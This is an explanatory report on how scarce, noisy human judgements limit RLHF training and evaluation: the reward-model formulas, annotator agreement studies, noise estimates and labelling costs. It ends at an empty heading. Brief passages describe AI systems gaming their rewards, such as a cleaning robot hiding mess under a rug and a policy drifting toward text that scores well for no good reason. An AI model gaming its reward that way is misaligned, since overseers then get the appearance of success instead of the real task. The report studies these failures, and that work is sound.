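# Limited and noisy human feedback as a bottleneck in training and evaluating AI systems

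## How do AI developers use human judgements, and why are they scarce?

Human feedback is any judgement by a person about an AI model's output that a developer uses to train or test the model. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This gives them knowledge and fluency, but it does not make them follow instructions, admit ignorance or refuse to help with a crime. Nobody has found a formula that measures those qualities, so developers pay annotators to read a model's responses and judge which are better. They also pay graders, who may be the same people, to test the finished model.

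Human judgements are scarce because a model can write thousands of responses in the time a person needs to read a few. That person may also misread them, or disagree with a colleague about which is best. Developers therefore have to use a small number of imperfect judgements to cover a very large number of responses.

### From one comparison to a trained model

The standard way to get more training from a limited number of human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. In RLHF, the rewards come indirectly from people.

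Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, includes two poems about a goldfish by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Poem A opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow", and poem B opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". If an annotator sees the request for a short goldfish poem, reads both, and prefers A, as Lambert does, that is one preference comparison. Annotators usually choose between responses instead of scoring them out of ten, because people are more consistent at choosing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores.

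*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a model that set the pattern for later chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When the team shuffled the comparisons together as separate data points, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass through the data.

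That model is the reward model. It takes any prompt and response, including ones that no annotator has seen, and returns a score. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two poems. Then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

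where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle.

The formula implies a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each comparison it is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. If the reward model currently puts A one point ahead and the annotator picked A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picked B, it is 1.31, and training pulls the two scores together. Over 100 annotators of whom 73 chose A, the loss is lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. The formula thus treats disagreement as information: a split vote means a close contest. But 27 dissenting votes have the same effect whether they came from people who weighed the poems and liked B,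 or from people who were not paying attention. The reward model sees only the tally.

The developer can now train the policy, which is the model itself viewed as a rule for producing responses. The policy writes a goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring poems more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The method saves human effort because people judge only a sample of responses and the reward model scores the rest.

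It is a fallible stand-in, most reliable on responses like those the annotators compared. If the policy wanders far from them, it may find strange text that scores well for no good reason. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy tries to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

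The best possible policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from this formula. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and A scores one point higher. The best policy writes A about seven times as often as B when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. The exponential magnifies a mistaken one-point gap just as much, so small errors in the reward can become large errors in the policy.

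Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts that relation to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. The developer can then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and fit the policy directly to the human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO saves computing and engineering but still requires the human comparisons.

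RLHF spread because a modest amount of feedback improved models a great deal. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters.

### Judging the finished model

The other main use of human judgement is evaluating models after training, as in that last result. For open-ended work such as poems, advice and summaries, the most direct test is to show people the output. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred one model's output to another's. They took the test prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Their largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points.

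A reward model cannot simply replace the graders here, because the policy was trained to score highly on that same reward model. Using the annotators who produced the training data as graders carries a similar risk, since the model might suit only them. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training annotators did.

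Other difficulties were harder to fix. The graders had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The team dropped an early question, whether a response was "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how someone might use the text. The instructions also changed between the two stages. Annotators labelling training data were told to put helpfulness to the user first, while graders in the final tests were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Someone who followed the instructions carefully could therefore prefer one response when labelling training data and the other in the final tests.

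Outside the laboratories, the public website Arena collects comparisons from ordinary users, who may also declare a tie. Whoever does the judging, errors in evaluation mislead developers about the model, and can keep them from noticing that errors in the training labels have made it worse.

### Noise, cost and bandwidth

Three separate limits make human judgements scarce, and a remedy for one can easily leave the others as they were.

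Noise, meaning wrong or inconsistent judgements, limits the quality of human feedback. Even though OpenAI screened and trained the InstructGPT annotators, they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Cost limits how many judgements developers can collect, because they must pay people for the time each one takes. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. Even developers with enough money may have to wait, because Lambert says that vendors are short of capacity and that annotators for mathematics or programming must be booked weeks ahead.

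Each human judgement would convey limited information even if every annotator were careful and worked for free. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, whether the responses are short poems or forty-page reports. An annotator who picked poem A may have noticed a clumsy third line in poem B, but the label doesn't record that. Some interfaces ask how strongly the annotator prefers one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have often reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The time annotators spend reading also limits how much information they can provide. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which applied the method to language models, annotators chose the best of four responses instead of the better of two, so that they provided a little more information for each prompt they read.

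Easing one limit makes another worse. Collecting five opinions on each pair of poems instead of one reduces noise but costs five times as much. Hurrying the annotators produces more labels per hour, but the labels will probably be worse.

Developers also can't stockpile comparisons for later. As the policy learns, it produces new kinds of response, and old comparisons become less informative about them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same endless rally over and over. Lambert similarly writes that preference data for language models works best when it comes from the current family of models, which means developers have to keep going back to the annotators.

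### Random and systematic error

Noise needs dividing further, because more labels cure one sort of error and do nothing for the other.

Random errors have no consistent direction. One tired annotator might click on poem B when they meant to choose A, and another might do the reverse. If each annotator independently picks the better poem 70% of the time, a majority of three will be right 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven 92%. Developers don't need repeated votes on the same pair, because a reward model pools evidence across thousands of similar pairs and the random errors tend to cancel out.

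Systematic error favours some feature of a response, such as its length. Suppose poem C is poem A with four flat lines added at the end, and 70% of annotators choose C because they like longer answers. A majority vote of eleven annotators will then prefer C, the worse poem, 92% of the time, and collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely. A reward model trained on these labels learns the preference for length as it would any other reliable pattern in the data.

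Both definitions depend on the word "better", whose meaning is not always clear. A noisy label is one that departs from the right label, so there must be a standard for what is right. Sometimes that standard is easy to set. In the full prompt for poem A, Lambert also asked for every sentence to begin with the letter g. Only poem A does this, so anyone who says otherwise is mistaken. There is no such test for which poem is lovelier. The standard might be the view of most annotators, of a professional poet, or of the person who asked for the poem, and these may well differ. Poem B ends with the fish dreaming of its bowl as home, and a reader who prefers it for that reason is not obviously wrong.

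A noise rate is the share of labels that differ from those a stated standard would give, so it depends on the standard. The same labels can have a different noise rate when they are compared with expert opinion instead of majority vote.

### Where the problem comes from

Researchers described the shortage before anyone had built a chatbot this way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted AI accidents by cause. In some cases, the designer gives the system the wrong objective. In others, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least recognise success by looking carefully, but doing so is too expensive to repeat often. The paper called this second problem scalable oversight.

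Amodei and colleagues used an office-cleaning robot as their running example. The real aim might be for the user to be happy with the work after inspecting it in detail for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. It can then satisfy the signal without achieving the real aim, for instance by sweeping the mess under a rug. They proposed studying agents that observe their true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, perhaps 10%, and must estimate the rest. One of their suggestions was to train a model to predict the missing rewards, which is what a reward model does.

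"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mostly treats careful human inspection as trustworthy. The problem it describes is mainly that such inspection is scarce, because it is expensive and people have limited time. Noise became unavoidable in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used feedback from real contractors.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games. A contractor watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average. A reward model learned from the answers while the agent trained against it. With about 700 comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. People gave feedback on less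 than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and a run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a skill for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

Unlike poems, games have a score, so the researchers could measure the effect of human error directly by replacing the contractor with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On most Atari games, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on the program's labels or slightly worse, and often matched agents trained on about 40% fewer of the program's labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested several causes, including mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace at which labels arrived. On Qbert, where short clips are confusing, the agent trained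 on human labels never got past the first level. On a four-legged robot task, however, human labels produced better results than the program's, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer a robot that stood upright, which helped the robot learn the task.

They also adjusted the formula to allow for human error. The plain Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the chance of a wrong choice shrinks to nothing as the gap d between two clips grows, but someone who has stopped concentrating can get even an obvious case wrong. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answers at random, which changes the predicted probability from σ(d) to 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05. The prediction can then never exceed 95%, so a single absurd label can no longer produce an enormous loss. The team did not measure the 10%, and it accounts only for random error, not for a contractor who reliably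 prefers the wrong thing.

### Human judgement in the models of 2026

Anthropic still uses human workers, whom it engages through outside data platforms. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists three jobs for them: selecting preferred responses, evaluating safety, and attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic gives the same account for its later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also used experts, who are scarcer, to test what Mythos 5.1 could contribute to dangerous biology. In one exercise, five PhD-level biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise ways of resisting engineered pathogens, and independent experts graded the results.

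Google (2026) includes human-preference data in its description of Gemini's post-training, the stage after training on text prediction, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions human-generated text, data that experienced professionals helped create from real office work, and users' interactions with ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, but has no separate entry for preference comparisons.

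Automatic checks and AI models now do part of the judging. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) names RLHF alongside training on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check such as a unit test computes without an annotator. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI described Astra as its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Lambert writes that outsiders do not know how much of the latest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI. He adds that, besides comparisons, developers now mainly pay people for new prompts and tasks hard enough to challenge the best models.

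## How often do human evaluators disagree, and why?

When two people compare the same pair of AI responses, they usually choose the same one between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% if both chose at random.

High agreement is hard to achieve even when annotators are closely supervised. In OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) gave annotators immediate feedback during training, answered questions in a shared chat room and fired the lowest performers. The annotators still agreed with one another only 72% of the time. Carelessness can't explain all of the disagreement, because the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

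Agreement depended heavily on how similar the two summaries were. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person, but only about 65% when both came from the same trained policy. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could resolve many of the disagreements.

In one hard case, annotators disagreed over two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be. She was afraid of crying while trying on dresses and offending her future mother-in-law, and she was also having trouble with her bridal party. Four annotators chose a summary that covered both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. Three chose a summary that was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Their instructions asked for both accuracy and coverage, and left them to work out the trade-off with practice.

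Other groups of evaluators agreed at similar rates. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among InstructGPT's training annotators and 77% in a separate group who had not taken the screening test. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The researchers had selected workers for the quality of their conversations with the model and had not filtered them by agreement. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students relabeled 720 of Anthropic's comparisons, with the added option of stating no preference. Two students gave the same verdict 59% of the time.

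More skilled graders agree somewhat more often. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) recruited 58 graders, mostly graduate students, to compare chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. On the first part, the graders agreed 81% of the time excluding ties and 63% including them. Professional graders in GDPval, OpenAI's later test of models on office work, agreed 71% of the time. Agreement also depends on what graders are judging. In *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, student annotators agreed 70% of the time on which response was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless.

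| Material | Who was compared with whom | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of four (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*) | Author and annotator | 38% (guessing gives 25%) |
| Reddit summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Two annotators | 72% |
| The same | Annotator and researcher | 77% |
| The same | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT responses (Ouyang and colleagues) | Two training annotators | 73% |
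| The same | Two annotators from the separate group | 77% |
| Anthropic's dialogues (Bai and colleagues) | Researcher and crowdworker | 63% |
| Anthropic's dialogues, labelled again (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Two graduate students | 59% with ties |
| MT-Bench, first part (Zheng and colleagues) | Two skilled graders | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |

These percentages are not all comparable, because people agree by luck less often when they have more options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected from chance, kappa is (A − C) / (1 − C), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected measures over raw percentages. With chance agreement at 50%, the Reddit annotators' 72% becomes a kappa of 0.44. With chance agreement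 at 33%, the MT-Bench graders' 63% also becomes about 0.44. People can agree much more on some material. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people labelled each of 1,994 items with an average kappa of 0.80.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure, but developers want to know how often their annotators are right. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree if both are right, which happens with probability p², or if both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is therefore

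A = p² + (1 − p)²,

and solving for p gives

p = ½ + ½√(2A − 1).

An agreement rate of 71% implies that each annotator is right about 82% of the time, and a rate of 63% implies about 75%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because two annotators disagree whenever just one of them is wrong.

The Reddit data allow a rough check. By the formula, annotators who agree 72% of the time are each right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. If the researchers were also right 83% of the time, they should agree with that majority 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement, up from 72% with single annotators. Much of the error was therefore random, at least when measured against the researchers' own opinions.

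The formula fails badly when annotators make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, 70% of annotators prefer a goldfish poem padded with flat lines because it is longer. Two annotators agree 58% of the time, from which the formula gives an accuracy of 70%, but their true accuracy is 30%. Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the agreement rate unchanged, so agreement alone cannot show whether annotators are usually right or usually wrong.

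The estimate is also too high when some comparisons are harder than others. If half the comparisons are obvious to everyone and the other half are toss-ups, annotators are right 75% of the time and also agree 75% of the time, but the formula puts their accuracy at 85%. This happens because the formula depends on the square of the distance between p and one half, which gives extra weight to the easy cases.

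The two people may also differ in ability, which affects how to interpret the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. If one person is right with probability p and the other with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers would have been right only about 66% of the time, rather than the 75% implied by assuming equal ability. When a comparison has no right answer, as with two equally good poems, p and q have no meaning.

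### Why published noise rates differ

Estimates of the noise rate in human preference data range from under 4% to almost 50%, largely because researchers define noise differently.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a range of 19–37% for crowd workers, citing the MT-Bench study. Those figures equal 100% minus the study's agreement rates of 81% and 63%. But those rates come from 58 skilled graders, whom Zheng and colleagues contrast with crowd workers. Disagreement also differs from error, because when two people disagree about which of two responses is better, only one of them is wrong. Under the formula above, a 19% disagreement rate means that each grader errs about 11% of the time. The 37% also includes cases in which one grader declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

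A second set of estimates comes from software. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab on several public datasets. Cleanlab trains a classifier, uses it to predict labels for examples it wasn't trained on, and flags dataset labels to which the classifier assigns a low probability. It flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, and 3.6% in HelpSteer, whose annotators scored each response separately.

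Carelessness by Anthropic's annotators probably does not explain the tenfold difference. Pan and colleagues study reward models that score one response at a time, and they count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the roughly 161,000 comparisons in its training set. They seem to have split each comparison into a "good" response and a "bad" one. A mediocre response is then labeled good if it was paired with a terrible one and bad if it was paired with an excellent one. A classifier that sees only one response cannot predict that label, even when the annotator chose correctly. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which also consists of comparisons, had the highest rate, at 48%.

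| Figure | Data | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | MT-Bench, ties left out | Disagreements between two graders | Gao and colleagues |
| 37% | MT-Bench, ties included | Disagreements between two graders | Gao and colleagues |
| 28–30% | Anthropic's data | Human labels that an AI evaluator did not match | Gao and colleagues |
| 26% | SHP | Human labels that a reward model did not match | Gao and colleagues |
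| 48% | SHP | Human labels that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| 39% | HH-RLHF | Human labels that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |
| 3.6% | HelpSteer | Human labels that Cleanlab flagged | Pan and colleagues |

The two SHP figures also use different standards. The 26% counts each mismatch with the human labels as the reward model's error, while the 48% counts each mismatch with the classifier as a human error. None of these figures compares the labels with a trusted judge's verdicts.

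### Mistakes, missing knowledge and unclear questions

Some disagreements are simply mistakes, and Kraus and Kroll warn that long or complicated tasks cause more of them by tiring annotators. They advise keeping tasks short and giving annotators a practice round.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an evaluator rushed or knew too little about the subject. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own lives, 468 online workers assessed 900 responses. Agreement between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human score better, at 0.58. When the researchers read cases where people and o3 disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suggested that the workers might have known too little about the subject or spent too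 little time on it.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) offers more direct evidence about expertise. Highly educated staff with repeated annotation training and outside annotators hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of responses on subjects such as logic and mathematics. For each pair, they could choose the better response or call the two equal. The trained staff agreed with an AI evaluator 64% of the time, and the outside annotators 44%. The 20-point gap cannot be attributed to knowledge alone, because the AI evaluator could be wrong and the groups differed in training as well as education.

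In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean-speaking annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 using a scoring guide and a reference answer. They gave identical scores 52% of the time and scores one point apart 31% of the time. They agreed most about the worst responses and least about the best. If this pattern holds generally, human judgements become less reliable as models improve, unless the evaluators improve too.

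Unclear questions cause disagreement even among careful people. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave a single verdict covering both helpfulness and safety agreed 62% of the time. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. Annotators no longer had to guess how much danger the developer would accept in exchange for a useful response.

Disagreement also depends on the format of the question. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the students judged the same material twice, once by choosing between two responses and once by scoring each response separately. A student's choice matched the one implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Disagreement on an item in one format correlated only weakly (0.2) with disagreement on it in the other. Few comparisons were hard in both formats, so a developer who discards "ambiguous" items may be discarding items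 that are ambiguous only in the format used.

Detailed rules can raise agreement between annotators without improving the labels. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and tried hard to make their annotators agree. They succeeded, but their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

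Scoring annotators against a flawed standard can also make good judgement look like noise. OpenAI's annotators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary that came with it. This surprised Stiennon and colleagues, so they examined 143 of the judgements. Annotators had strongly preferred the opening sentences in 20 of them. Of those 20 reference summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

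Annotators who consult a chatbot pose the opposite problem, because their labels can look unusually consistent. Two people who paste the same comparison into the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes, and the agreement formula will overstate their accuracy. Even seeing a model's opinion can sway people. When Zheng and colleagues showed graders a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own, the graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some may have been correcting a real mistake, but their labels were no longer independent of the model's.

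### Differences of value

Attentive people who understand the question may still disagree because they care about different things. To study this, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had a model write 62,612 requests to an AI system, ranging from innocent to plainly harmful, and selected 150, most of them borderline. Each of 100 people then rated all 150 for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed more about requests of moderate to high harm than about less harmful ones. One request they disagreed about asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm.

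People who had seen more online abuse or used social media more tended to give higher harm ratings. Men, political liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. The choice of annotators therefore affects what a reward model learns.

Still, raters' traits did not help much in predicting their ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while the content of the request explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lay between requests, which left little for traits to explain. They also found that safety models predicted ratings better when adjusted to the individual. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and it could come from personal values that no questionnaire captured or from people answering more or less at random.

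### Answers without opinions

People often answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback contains them too, and that developers should check whether an answer expresses a preference before working out how to combine it with other people's.

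They distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of answer. People form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so different wording may produce a different answer. A measurement artefact comes from confusion or inattention. A genuine preference stays the same when someone repeats or rewords the question.

They searched PluriHarms and PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which people scored the responses, for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 37%. The overall PRISM rate is less certain, because the main text gives 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix gives 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity cutoff.

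Some PRISM annotators rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave it very different scores. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in response to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's refusal to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's words.

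Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such exact repeats with a gap of at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in the data as a whole. The classification also relied on judgement. The team classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they had treated small talk as one sign of a non-attitude. PRISM's ratings also came from whole conversations, so the same greeting may have followed different messages each time.

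PluriHarms looked at the effect of wording, using seven pairs of similar requests. The researchers considered three of the pairs equivalent, but 17% of the time an annotator's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. Across all annotators, however, the first version scored 15 points higher on average, so the two may not be as equivalent as the researchers assumed. In the other four pairs, a single researcher had judged one request to be clearly worse, and 8% of the ratings reversed that order by more than 15 points.

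The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators also gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency matters more than random noise would. The team simulated panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. PluriHarms reports that removing inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but in its appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure seems to add these two results, which total 28 verdicts, or 18.7%, even though the second comes from removing the more consistent annotators.

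The measure of inconsistency also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests, so someone who carefully separates them may look inconsistent, while someone who rates every request on a theme at 90 looks both consistent and strict. This could explain part of the 13-point difference.

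Ghafouri and colleagues argue that non-attitudes should be discarded and confusing questions rewritten. They accept that statistical models with separate settings for each annotator exist, but point out that adding a noise setting does neither of these things. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain annotators' inconsistency, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with wording and subject. Personal traits hardly predicted it, so developers cannot screen it out when hiring annotators.

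They respond to the objection that checking is too expensive by saying that showing annotators 5% of their items a second time would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They also consider whether automatic checks will make human preferences less important, and answer that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still rely on those preferences. The most practical objection is that existing methods work well enough, and here they concede that nobody yet knows how common these answers are in commercial data or whether removing them produces a better reward model.

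Some evidence casts doubt on that last point. When Stiennon and colleagues left out annotators with poor agreement rates, their reward model did not improve, and including even low-confidence labels was better than omitting them.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

The usual practice is to reduce each comparison to a single verdict, by majority vote or by asking only one person. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that this erases legitimate differences of opinion. They cite a study by Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error. If the other cases reflect real differences in what people want, a model trained on the majority's choices will be confidently wrong about what everyone else wants.

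Disagreement among evaluators can also make a reward model more accurate. Gooding (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that reward models for summarisation were more accurate when their training data included comparisons with varying agreement. One plausible reason is that a reward model trained only on clear-cut cases never learns which differences are small.

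Whether a dissenting label is an error depends on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possibilities. If annotators apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than its staff could handle, a label the developer would reject is a mistake. If they provide evidence about which responses are good, disagreement among capable annotators is a reason to doubt which response is better. The paper places Anthropic's early work in this second category because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. If annotators have some authority to decide how a model behaves, a minority can be outvoted without being mistaken.

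Kraus and Kroll argue that the right way to handle disagreement depends on the task. If annotators are counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, disagreement is an error that should be fixed. Identifying sexist language requires annotators to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so developers should record the whole spread of answers. Some of those answers will still be mistakes, they add, so developers shouldn't treat them all as equally valid.

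Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each annotator's labels and to choose annotators as carefully as pollsters choose a sample. They acknowledge that this costs more and that it is still difficult to separate real differences from errors. They also accept that some decisions must have a single outcome, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a chatbot has to either answer or refuse.

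Asking the same person twice helps separate the causes of disagreement. Two people who disagree but each stick to their answer probably have different values or understand the question differently. Asking for their reasons would reveal if "helpful" means informative to one and comforting to the other, in which case a clearer question may resolve the disagreement. When someone contradicts their own earlier answer, there is little reason to preserve either one. Most public preference datasets do not allow this check, because they record one verdict per comparison and rarely show anyone the same comparison twice.

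## What does a human judgement cost, and how much does it tell a model?

Asking everyone twice would double the cost, which depends mainly on who is answering. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects the hourly rates that data companies advertise for training and testing AI models. On 4 December 2026, companies' median rates for work in English ranged from $12 to $160. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, they ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120.

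General annotators earn much less. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) puts pay on Surge's main work platform at around $30 an hour, which was generous for the industry. A decade earlier, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled pictures of cats and dogs for pennies. The price of a judgement has risen as models have improved, because judging medical advice takes medical training and recognising a cat does not.

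### From an hourly rate to the price of a label

Most developers buy annotation through a vendor, so they pay more than the annotator receives. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, one of the largest vendors, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. At that ratio, an hour for which the contractor earns $100 costs the developer $150.

The cost of a judgement also depends on how long it takes. The contractors who compared one-second clips of Atari games in 2017 needed about four seconds for each comparison. At today's rate of $45 an hour, made up of $30 in pay and the vendor's share, each label would cost 5 cents. If comparing two chatbot answers takes five minutes, the label costs $3.75. Professional graders in GDPval took about an hour over each comparison. With the vendor's share included, that hour costs $150 for an expert paid $100 an hour and $600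 for a lawyer paid $400. The most expensive of these labels costs 12,000 times as much as the cheapest, although each records a single choice between two options.

Developers also pay for labels they never use. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the buyer and vendor still refining the instructions during the early weeks. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of those early batches and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If a quarter of the labels are unusable, each usable label costs a third more than its list price.

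### The market for human data

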